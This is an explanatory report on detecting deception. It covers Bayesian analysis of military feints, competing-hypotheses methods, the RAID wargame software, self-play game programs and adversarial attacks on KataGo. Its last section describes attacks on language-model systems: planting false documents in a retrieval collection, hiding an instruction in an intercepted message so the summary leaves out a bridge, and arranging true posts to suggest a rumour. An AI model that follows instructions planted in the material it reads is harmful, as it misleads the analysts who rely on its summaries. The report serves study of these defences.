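|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | 50% | 62% | 61% | 38% |
| Normandy, no deception | 25% | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Normandy with deception | 25% | 35% | 39% | 62% |

Radio traffic quickly rules out an ordinary Normandy landing, but it hardly separates a Calais landing from a deception, since the likelihood ratio of Calais to deception is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. More traffic slowly shifts the estimate towards deception because of the guess that deceivers transmit a little more reliably than a real army. If both probabilities were 0.8, no amount of traffic would separate the two.

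The first calculation wrongly treated the two observations as independent. If the Allies might be faking the traffic, an analyst who hears it once will probably hear it again, even if they are going to Normandy. With the figures above, the probability of hearing the traffic before a Normandy landing is 0.5 for the first observation and rises to 0.82 for the second once the first has been heard. The second observation is then about as likely under either landing site, so it adds almost no evidence about which one the Allies have chosen.

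A different kind of evidence can help. Suppose aerial photographs show landing craft opposite Calais with probability 0.8 if Calais is the target, 0.1 if the Allies plan an ordinary Normandy landing, and 0.2 if they are using deception. The last figure is low because convincing dummy craft take a lot of work. If one observation of radio traffic has put the probability of Calais at 62 per cent, finding the craft would raise it to 87 per cent and finding none would lower it to 28 per cent.

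Even an inconclusive answer can change a decision. Suppose the Germans would suffer 2 units of military loss wherever the Allies land if they keep their reserves halfway between the two sites. If they move the reserves to Calais, they would suffer no losses if the landing comes there and 10 units if it does not. Moving them is worthwhile only if Calais is more than 80 per cent likely. A commander should therefore send the reserves to Calais if the estimate is 98 per cent, but keep them back if it is 61 per cent.

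### Working out who benefits

*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes how software might look for deception by identifying which hypothesis would benefit the enemy most if his opponent accepted it. The software might also find the preconditions of each enemy plan, since the enemy has most reason to hide or fake those.

In the landing example, the Allies benefit from a German belief in Calais only if they are going somewhere else. If they were really going to Calais, they would want to keep their radios quiet, and the 0.8 probability of heavy traffic in that case did not reflect this. If that probability were 0.3, one observation of heavy traffic would lower the probability of Calais from 50 to 38 per cent, so apparent evidence for Calais would count against it. The right figure depends on how well a real army could hide its signals, which Patton's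 staff could not do on the way to Bastogne.

The enemy's likely gain also helps an analyst estimate the prior, the probability of deception before any evidence arrives. As with the decoy heaters, a deception is worth attempting when the expected gain outweighs the resources it uses. False radio traffic requires some operators and equipment, and it might keep whole divisions away from the landing beaches. An analyst who made this comparison would give deception a substantial prior even if he had never encountered a false army group.

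Historical frequencies are harder to use. Deception occurred in 84 per cent of Whaley's strategic cases, but he selected cases that involved surprise or deception, so the proportion among all major operations must be lower. The share of reports that are deceptive is no better a guide, because a single deception plan may produce hundreds of deceptive reports.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's prior for deception. If he gives deception only 5 per cent of Normandy's share, the probability of Calais after two observations of traffic is 93 per cent; if he gives it 90 per cent, the probability is 47 per cent. More traffic would do little to show which prior was better.

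Inferring deception from what the enemy would gain also requires knowing what the enemy values. Kott and Ownby point out that culture, doctrine and psychology can lead an enemy to choose a plan that is not the best in theory. A program built to assume a perfectly calculating opponent may therefore flag a poor choice as a clever deception.

### Suspecting too much

*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) gives several reasons why analysts see deception where there is none. Past deceptions come easily to mind because historians write about them, while operations without deception attract little attention. People also like to explain events as planned, and a deception is more satisfying than a blunder or a misunderstood order. Intelligence officers have a further incentive to find deception because they often take its discovery as a sign of sophisticated analysis.

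An analyst can make almost any evidence fit a theory of deception, so Heuer considers such a theory nearly impossible to disprove once someone has adopted it. He writes that the CIA struggled with this problem when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence, was genuine.

Probability theory provides a partial safeguard. Suppose an analyst says that if the Allies are running a deception, heavy radio traffic is 90 per cent likely, because they want him to hear it. The radios then fall silent, and he says that silence is also 90 per cent likely under deception, because the Allies are hiding something. The two statements cannot both be true of the same hypothesis, since the probabilities of traffic and silence must add up to 100 per cent. Software can enforce this rule if analysts enter their probabilities before the evidence arrives, but they can still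 invent a new deception hypothesis afterwards to fit whatever they saw.

A deceiver can also exploit suspicion. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes a tactic called "double play", in which the deceiver lets the target see weak, suspicious-looking signs of the truth so that the target dismisses it. A system that judges a plan less likely whenever the enemy seems to advertise it would be vulnerable to this tactic.

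### Magruder's principle

Consultants for the CIA drew up ten maxims of deception in the late 1970s. The best known is Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general, which holds that it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change it. Heuer reached the same conclusion from psychological experiments, in which people tended to fit new information into their existing beliefs.

Bayes' theorem explains part of the advantage. Suppose that a deceiver wants a commander to be at least 95 per cent sure that Calais is the target, and that the commander, who has not considered deception, treats each observation of radio traffic as eight times as likely if Calais is the target than if it is not. One observation is enough if he already thinks Calais is 80 per cent likely, but the deceiver needs three if he starts at 20 per cent.

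Human habits increase the advantage. Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. People kept their impression of how well they had done even after they were told the scores were false. Impressions from a double agent may persist in the same way after he is exposed. British intelligence once tried to discredit one of its own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

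The order in which evidence arrives also causes errors. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, according to Heuer, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before and did not systematically review the accumulated evidence. Software can review all the evidence each time a report arrives. It can also remove everything that came from a discredited agent and recalculate, which is very hard for a person. But the prior still reflects its users' expectations, and a deceiver who knows those expectations can exploit them much as he would with people.

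### Comparing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which he developed at the CIA in the 1970s and published in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along one side and the evidence along the other. He works through one piece of evidence at a time, noting how well it fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, he checks which few items his conclusion depends on and lists future events that would show he was wrong.

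In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out the method, Heuer warns against rejecting deception just because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. He advises keeping the hypothesis until something disproves it. But he had earlier called deception almost impossible to disprove, so an analyst who followed this advice strictly might never reject it. Assigning probabilities avoids this difficulty, because a hypothesis can stay in the calculation at 1 or 2 per cent without affecting most decisions.

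Stech and Elsässer argue that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive, because it encourages them to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence and to neglect how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. In their example, inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that it is probably enriching uranium. But companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. (Krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent reactor fuel, not of enrichment, but the reasoning is the same.) Suppose the prior probability of a secret programme is 10 per cent, and a country with one would release detectable krypton 90 per cent of the time. Detecting krypton raises the probability to 91 per cent if countries without a programme release it 1 per cent of the time, but only to 17 per cent if pipeline tests make that figure 50 per cent. A government that wanted to frighten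 its neighbours could also release krypton on purpose.

Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, object to another part of ACH, the advice to discard evidence that hardly distinguishes between the hypotheses. A deceiver concentrates on faking or hiding the strongest indicators, so the weak ones may be the only genuine evidence left. Suppose that one strong item favours Calais by 5 to 1 and four weak, independent items each favour Normandy by 5 to 3. Starting from even odds, the probability of Calais is 83 per cent with the strong item alone and 39 per cent with all five items.

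The ACH table has a related problem with items of evidence that aren't independent. An analyst who fills it in item by item has no obvious place to record that one deceiver could have arranged several of the items together, which was the most important fact in the landing example.

### Separating a trick from a broken sensor

Stech and Elsässer's version, ACH-CD (CD stands for counter-deception), requires two probabilities for every item, one if the hypothesis is true and one if it is false. Their software links these in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each event changes the probabilities of the events connected to it. It then ranks possible observations, including absences, by likelihood ratio. The ranking helps analysts decide where to look and shows which observations an enemy would most need to hide or fake.

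They distinguish local deception from global deception. Local deception includes an agent inventing a report to earn more money and, under their definition, faults such as a broken camera. Global deception is the enemy's coordinated plan. A single false report may look the same in both cases, but a coordinated plan should form a consistent pattern across different sensors, events and weeks, while unrelated faults should not.

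To find such patterns, they draw on R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. Jones recommended examining anything odd through several independent channels, such as photographs and intercepted signals, and at different levels of detail. He also advised looking beyond averages. If a genuine headquarters sends between 20 and 180 messages a day and a suspect one sends between 95 and 105, both may average 100, but the second one's traffic is suspiciously steady.

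Jones also suggested experiments that force the enemy to reveal something. In 1942 American codebreakers knew that Japan was planning to attack a place it called "AF", and they suspected this was Midway Island. The garrison sent an uncoded radio message saying the island was short of water. Japanese listeners reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed that AF was Midway.

Stech and Elsässer used the Battle of Midway to demonstrate their method from the Japanese side. Japan's plan assumed that its invasion would surprise the American fleet and that American carriers would arrive only afterwards. But the Americans had reconstructed most of the plan and used false radio traffic to make it seem that their carriers were still in the South Pacific. Stech and Elsässer gave the Japanese assumption a prior probability of 70 per cent and an American ambush 9 per cent. When they added the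 evidence available to Japan, the probability of an ambush rose to 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June, the day before the battle.

Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose these numbers. A rise from 9 to 98 per cent requires evidence that favours an ambush by about 500 to 1. If the items of evidence were independent, overestimating each of nine likelihood ratios by a factor of two would be enough to produce that result. Their simpler table is much less decisive. Of its 18 items, nine supported an ambush and seven opposed it, while eight supported the Japanese assumption and nine opposed it. One of the 18 was a Japanese scout's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, when it was too late to change the plan.

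The table does support Stech and Elsässer's more modest conclusion that the Japanese planners had no good reason to be so confident. They also suggest that Japan could have feinted towards Australia or New Guinea as a test. If no carriers had responded, the radio traffic that placed them nearby would have looked false.

### Controlled tests of competing hypotheses

Controlled tests of ACH have been disappointing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to two groups of analysts from the same intake. One group had just learned ACH and used it, while the other had not been trained in it and could use any method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent.

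Both groups were also prone to an unpacking effect, the tendency to give a possibility more total probability when it is divided into parts. This could easily happen when analysts add deception to a list. In the landing example, the analyst divided Normandy's 50 per cent without changing the total, but a person dividing it by instinct might end up with a total of 65.

Mandel and colleagues reduced the average error by 61 per cent when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up correctly, and then combined the answers of several analysts. Software can do both automatically.

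In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or not. Those who used it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias.

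These results give armies little reason to rely on ACH as a general aid to judgement. They are weaker evidence about whether it helps detect deception, because none of the tests included a deceiver. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) notes that earlier evaluations even assumed the evidence was perfectly accurate. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial of ACH-CD.

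### Nine feints

One part of DARPA's RAID software predicted the enemy's movements and suggested responses, while a deception module looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces. According to *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006), the deception module used both the observations and what the enemy would have to give up to carry out a deception and would gain if it worked. It also used game theory to infer what strategy might have produced a misleading picture.

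The programme's first phase included two experiments in 2005, both wargames of the kind already described. The commander played each scenario twice from the same starting positions, once with help from RAID and once with help from a human staff, and the enemy players did not know which he had. The organisers left several days between the two games, varied which kind of help came first, and discarded a few pairs of games when something compromised the comparison.

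Both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit, so the deception module could look only for feints and other misdirection. The enemy players attempted nine feints. RAID recognised four and the human staff recognised three.

Ownby and Kott call this encouraging but acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. With only nine feints, RAID's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 14 and 79 per cent. If the software really caught 44 per cent of feints and the staff 33 per cent, researchers would need to test each on about 300 feints to have a good chance of confirming the difference. Ownby and Kott also don't report the number of false alarms, so readers cannot calculate how much an alarm from either should change a commander's mind.

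The most informative result may be that both the software and the staff missed more than half of the feints even though they could see every unit on the battlefield. The players had to infer the purpose of the movements from a few minutes of manoeuvre.

RAID predicted where enemy teams would go with about half the staff's average error. The commander also scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games, though chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in four. In the second experiment, his average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

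RAID also tried to recognise the enemy's emotions. The organisers had told some enemy teams to act out particular emotions, and the software generally identified the same teams as the staff did, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team beside the commander's force as cowardly. The commander kept advancing without reinforcing that flank, and the team never attacked. An enemy who knew about this feature could have told a brave team to act timidly until the commander had moved on. Kott and Ownby's list of the program's challenges included the general problem of how to stop an enemy from using RAID's pattern recognition to deceive its users.

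### Hidden forces and what followed

In later games, each side's forces were hidden from the other. Kott and Milks report that the commander typically began with information on 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy force, and then received only what his soldiers and sensors could realistically observe. The software and the staff had to estimate where the remaining enemy teams were.

RAID was clearly better at this. By the measure based on the better half of each estimate, 60 per cent of its estimates were accurate to within 76 metres, compared with 115 metres for the staff. About 34 per cent of its estimates and 10 per cent of the staff's were accurate to within 50 metres. Workload may explain part of the gap, because the staff had to draw and record their estimates by hand during a fast battle, while the software logged a position for every unit once a minute.

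Estimating hidden positions is closely related to detecting deception, since the enemy players were concealing their teams, but it mostly involves finding what is hidden rather than recognising what is false. A program can do well by knowing the streets, the range of each weapon and where an ambush would be useful. Kott and Milks give no new count of feints, so the figures for the nine feints from 2005 remain the only ones published on whether RAID could recognise a false move.

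The US Army tested RAID with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, where a company commander used it from a command vehicle and battalion staff used it at a workstation. The program read reports of enemy sightings from the Army's battle command system and estimated likely ambush sites, concealed positions and escape routes. As of 2007, the Army also planned to try RAID's methods in an experimental version of DCGS-A, its system for combining intelligence reports. Kott and Milks say the Army was adopting RAID, but they rely on reports from 2007 and 2008 and give no evidence that it detected a real enemy's deception in combat.

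## Does learning by self-play prepare a system for deception?

A program can also learn about deception through self-play, in which it plays a game repeatedly against versions of itself and strengthens the choices that led to wins. If the game involves hidden information, the program will encounter bluffs once bluffing helps one version win, so nobody has to collect historical examples. Self-play may also lead to an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy limits what any opponent can win, even with a bluff the program has never encountered.

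### A one-card bluffing game

Two players, a bettor and a caller, each put one coin in the pot. The bettor draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and looks at it in secret. He can either show it at once, winning the pot if it is high and losing it if it is low, or bet another coin. If he bets, the caller either folds and gives up the pot or matches the bet and sees the card.

The bettor should always bet with a high card. If he never bets with a low one, the caller can fold to every bet, and the bettor breaks even on average. If he bets with every low card, the caller can call every bet, and the bettor again breaks even on average.

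He does better by bluffing with some of his low cards. Folding costs the caller 1. Calling wins him 2 against a bluff and loses him 2 against a high card. If p is the probability that a bet is a bluff, the caller is indifferent when

2p − 2(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 1/4.

The bettor reaches this figure by bluffing with one low card in three, since he then makes three honest bets for every bluff. The caller, in turn, calls with a probability c that makes a bluff no better than showing the low card and losing 1:

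(1 − c) − 2c = −1, which gives c = 2/3.

At these frequencies the bettor gains an average of a third of a coin per hand, whether the caller always calls or always folds, and even if the caller knows exactly how often he bluffs. By calling two bets in three, the caller limits his average loss to at most a third of a coin per hand, whatever the bettor does.

The caller knows that one bet in four is a bluff but never learns to tell which. His strategy only limits how much his opponent can gain by bluffing, much as a commander who keeps reserves between two threatened beaches limits his losses without knowing where the enemy will land.

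Equilibrium play also passes up gains against weak opponents. If the caller always folded, a bettor who bluffed with every low card would win a whole coin per hand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against past versions of itself and deliberately flawed opponents to exploit such mistakes. But a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness gives up the guarantee, and a deceiver could fake the weakness.

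### From poker to Stratego

In simple self-play, each side would keep reacting to the other's latest strategy, as in the launcher and heater game, so bluffing would come and go in a cycle instead of settling at these frequencies. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats stability as the main problem in self-play even for Go, where nothing is hidden.

Poker programs overcame this difficulty years ago. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with "overbets", unusually large bets that top players did not then use. The one-card game suggests why such bets can pay. If the bettor adds b coins instead of one, his best bluffing frequency and his average gain are both

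b ÷ (b + 2).

With a bet of 10, he can bluff with five low cards in six and gain five sixths of a coin per hand.

The most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A player in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board wargame won by capturing the enemy's flag, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece, so players can advance a weak piece as if it were strong or leave a strong one looking harmless.

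DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. These figures come from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who developed a rival program, Ataraxos. They add that the website's players were far below the top level by then and did not know they were facing a program.

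Ataraxos trained without human games. Over 163 million games of self-play, one network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. To prevent the cycle of bluffing and calling, Sokota and colleagues added a penalty that kept the program's choices partly random. They made large adjustments early in training, then reduced both the penalty and the size of the adjustments. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became less varied and often easy to exploit. Training cost less than 8,000 dollars at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated 3 to 4.5 million dollars for DeepNash.

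Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025. Niemeijer had three weeks, would be paid for each win and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Players noticed that it used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider far too risky.

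Ataraxos also uses a network, trained on its own games, to predict the ranks of the enemy's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program draws likely arrangements from these predictions and plays out its options against them. But the predictions and the simulated replies are both modeled on an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. A penalty keeps this search close to the moves learned in training. Without the penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved with no search, because the search relied on quirks of the program's own play that other opponents did not share.

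Self-play has since worked in Generals.io, an online game closer to manoeuvre warfare. Armies move across a grid under "fog of war", and a player can feint towards one flank to cover an attack on the other. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained only against its current self and was rewarded only for the final result. The program beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

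In games the program played against itself, Straka and colleagues found that one part of the network seemed to track the enemy's hidden base. After first contact, but before the base came into view, it pointed to within one small block of the right place on 79 per cent of turns, against 12 per cent for a random guess. An opponent who moved his armies specifically to mislead the program might hide his base better.

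### A champion that loses to a weak player

The clearest evidence of what an opponent trained to exploit a self-play program can do comes from Go, although Go has no hidden information. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could see how the copy responded to any position, but could not read its parameters.

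The main attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version that chose moves without searching ahead, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

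Amateurs can beat this attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A single scale of playing strength therefore cannot predict who will win.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well before that point and corrects only mistakes that show up in the program's own games. Suppose that KataGo misjudges a kind of position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the error would raise its win rate in self-play by at most 0.001 percentage points. Its self-play opponent misjudges the position too, so it may not exploit the error. But an attacker who can steer every game into that kind of position would win nearly every time.

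Humans could also exploit the weakness, and other programs shared it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Other people used it against several other leading programs. An enemy could similarly develop a trick on a program he owns and use it against one he has never examined.

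### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired program and against two repairs of their own. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in patches.

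| Repair | New attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Tempts the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
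| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The defender from the nine rounds usually beat every earlier attacker. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, but it almost never won once the defender searched deeply. Still, the defender had learned to resist particular rings but not the general rule, which people can explain to beginners. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent that works out its moves exactly as the program does gives it little reason to explore. No later repair that withstands newly trained attackers appears to be public.

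Training against a varied population of opponents may help, but it has not removed the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods in a two-player game. The resulting programs were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a dedicated attacker eventually beat all of them more than half the time. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, in which a program called Solly became steadily harder for attackers to exploit as its self-play continued. Ataraxos might be similarly hard to exploit, but 20 games against a champion are a much weaker test than training an attacker against it, which is how KataGo was defeated.

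### What war lacks

The caller's guarantee in the one-card game depends on his knowing the rules. Suppose he has learned to call two bets in three, but the bettor's deck contains 80 per cent high cards. The caller now loses up to 1.13 coins per hand, which is more than three times the limit he expected and more than he would lose by always folding. An army could make the same mistake if its simulation underestimated how many of the enemy's launchers were real, because its strategy would be an equilibrium of a different game from the one it faced.

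Games also have a fixed set of moves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs in small poker games and other settings by letting an adversary remove some of their options. The programs did badly when the adversary chose which options to remove, and longer training did not restore their performance. In war, jamming or a destroyed bridge can remove an option. The enemy can also add moves, such as a new decoy, that no version of the program could have tried.

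In Stratego, each player tries to capture the other's flag. Armies value ground, casualties and time, and their commanders may weigh these differently. An enemy's unusual aims alone would not break the guarantee in a zero-sum game, because it only limits the program's own losses. But many military contests are not zero-sum, and the guarantee may not hold in them. In the launcher and heater game, for example, an attacker who strikes one hot object in ten breaks even at equilibrium but loses 2.5 if the deceiver heats every decoy.

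The guarantee also applies only to games with two players. When there are more, two players can hurt another by cooperating, or even by making mistakes that happen to help each other, so an equilibrium strategy no longer limits a player's losses. An army may have to deal with an enemy, that enemy's allies and a neutral government that could join either side.

Finally, self-play needs a huge number of games. Ataraxos trained on 163 million, which would take about three million years to play at the RAID wargames' rate of 40 to 60 a year.

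### How much a simulator can supply

Designers of military simulators have to choose the rules, moves and scoring. Board wargames already have all three in a rulebook, which makes them convenient for research such as *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). Reinforcement learning, the general method behind self-play, strengthens choices that lead to reward, including moves that work only because of an error in the simulator, such as a hill that wrongly hides vehicles from radar.

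Making a simulator more realistic makes it slower. Straka and colleagues' simulator can play more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor, but its map has at most 23 squares on each side and it resolves combat by subtraction. If a detailed military simulation took one minute per game, 163 million games would take about 113 days on 1,000 computers. At one hour per game, they would take almost 19 years. Designers can save time by leaving out weather or radio traffic, but a deceiver might use either one.

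The simulated enemy also has to be able to deceive. CADET, an American battle-planning program that Kott and Ownby describe, predicted enemy reactions with rules written by experts. For example, if one friendly unit was to pass through another's lines, the program assumed that enemy artillery within range would fire. Officers graded plans without knowing which came from CADET. They gave its plans an average of 4.2 out of 10, against 4.4 for plans by human staffs, and never felt that it had neglected the enemy. But CADET did not reason about deception, and Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight largely an illusion. A system trained against such an enemy might never encounter a feint, even if it became very good at beating tactics that follow doctrine.

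Self-play would replace those written rules with an opponent that learns. That opponent could learn to feint only if the simulator hid each side's forces from the other and allowed movements meant only to mislead.

Sokota and colleagues claim that their methods bring practical AI within reach for many problems with "fast, accurate simulators", and they list military conflict among the situations that involve hidden information. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers, is more cautious in a Polish news report, RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*. He says people must decide whether to act on such a program's recommendations, and to do so they first need to be able to assess the reasons behind them.

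An army could use self-play more modestly, to produce opponents for testing. It could freeze its system and train an attacker against it in the simulator, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. Each successful attack would reveal a weakness before the enemy found it, but officers would have to check that the trick also worked outside the simulator.

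## Can language models and the analysts who use them see through false reports?

Many military deceptions consist of words, and armed forces now use language models to summarise agents' reports, intercepted messages and news. A typical system searches a collection for documents relevant to an analyst's question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. A deceiver who gets a false document into the collection can change the answer without poisoning the model's training data.

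A deceiver can also hide an instruction to the model in a document. The model receives the question and the documents as one sequence of text, so it may follow an instruction in an intercepted message to leave out a certain bridge. This can work without anyone believing a falsehood, and every statement in the summary may be true. An analyst who opened the original message would probably notice the instruction, unless the deceiver had made it invisible on the page. Developers can reduce the risk by marking which text comes from documents and limiting what the model may do, but they can't remove it this way because the model still processes all the text in the same way.

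### True reports from a deceiver

An analyst needs to judge separately whether a report is true and whether somebody wants him to believe it. A double agent may send true reports to earn trust, and an honest scout may report something false by mistake. Checking facts answers only the first question. To answer the second, the analyst needs to know where the report came from, who could have arranged for him to see it, and what they would gain.

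The wording of a report is a poor guide to its author's intentions. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model could reword deceptive statements so that a classifier labelled them truthful. The model changed the text more than people did, and almost all its changes made the statements look more truthful. Deceivers can now make their prose sound honest with very little effort.

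### False sources that agree

Ten reports that agree are worth no more than one if the same deceiver controls all the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how language models weigh sources. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured the effect of the sources as

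source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources).

A model might give answer A a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 65 per cent when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B. Its preference for the agency over the user is then 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse this preference. They also favoured accounts with more followers, which a deceiver can fake. When Schuster and colleagues allowed the models to reply that the question couldn't be answered, most still chose one of the two answers more than half the time.

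Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and larger recent models may behave differently. They were also given only the sources, whereas an intelligence system might have satellite images or earlier reports to compare with them.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) proposes instructing a model to treat a perfectly coordinated consensus as a sign of low credibility. This could expose a careless deceiver, but honest witnesses to a real event also agree on the main facts, and a careful deceiver can add small disagreements. A record of where each source got its information would be more useful.

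Some systems have several copies of a model discuss the evidence, in the hope that they will correct one another. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one member of such a group gave false testimony while another supplied the truth. Of the members who held only the true account after the first round, 82.87 per cent had also picked up the false one by the second, compared with 38.31 per cent of those who held only the false account and then picked up the true one. The false account may have spread more because the liar had the most important role in the group and the truthful witness a secondary one, rather than because it was false.

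Cautious wording does not stop a false claim from spreading. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that when models were given their own output as source material, complete false claims became more common even as the models endorsed them less openly. A claim that one summary introduces with "reportedly" can therefore survive into the next, where an analyst may mistake it for confirmation from a second source.

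### Misleading with true statements

A deceiver can also mislead with only true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects true fragments about a news event and arranges them into social media posts that suggest a chosen rumour without stating it. One set of posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. A model that read them concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths.

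Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six events. Each model summarised the posts without knowing the rumour, then judged whether they supported it. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours. Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were arranged. The full system got 77.0 per cent of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours accepted, compared with 26.8 per cent when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt.

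These figures measure how often the models accepted claims that the posts did not establish, not how often the models were wrong. One of the rumours, that the gunman who attacked the Canadian parliament in 2014 was a convert to Islam, was true. But a system that accepts true rumours on inadequate evidence will also accept false ones.

Hu and colleagues tried taking a majority vote among five runs of a model, and also tried having another model review the five reports along with the posts. Acceptance of rumours stayed above 50 per cent with both methods. Voting helps only when each voter is right more often than not. If five independent voters each accept a rumour 70 per cent of the time, the majority will accept it about 84 per cent of the time.

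A better remedy was a program that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and warns the model if none does. It improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The program doesn't check the motive behind a post, so one that stated the falsehood outright could pass as direct support.

### Lies in Diplomacy

The best measurements of strategic lying come from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues had players mark each message they received as believable or not and each message they sent as truthful or not, so the senders themselves identified which messages they meant to deceive with. Over 12 games, the players sent 17,289 messages and marked 842 of them, or 4.9 per cent, as lies.

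Peskov and colleagues reported that their best program predicted lies nearly as well as the players did, though that was a low standard. In a later comparison, *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version of the program caught 17 per cent of lies and that only 26 per cent of its alarms were correct.

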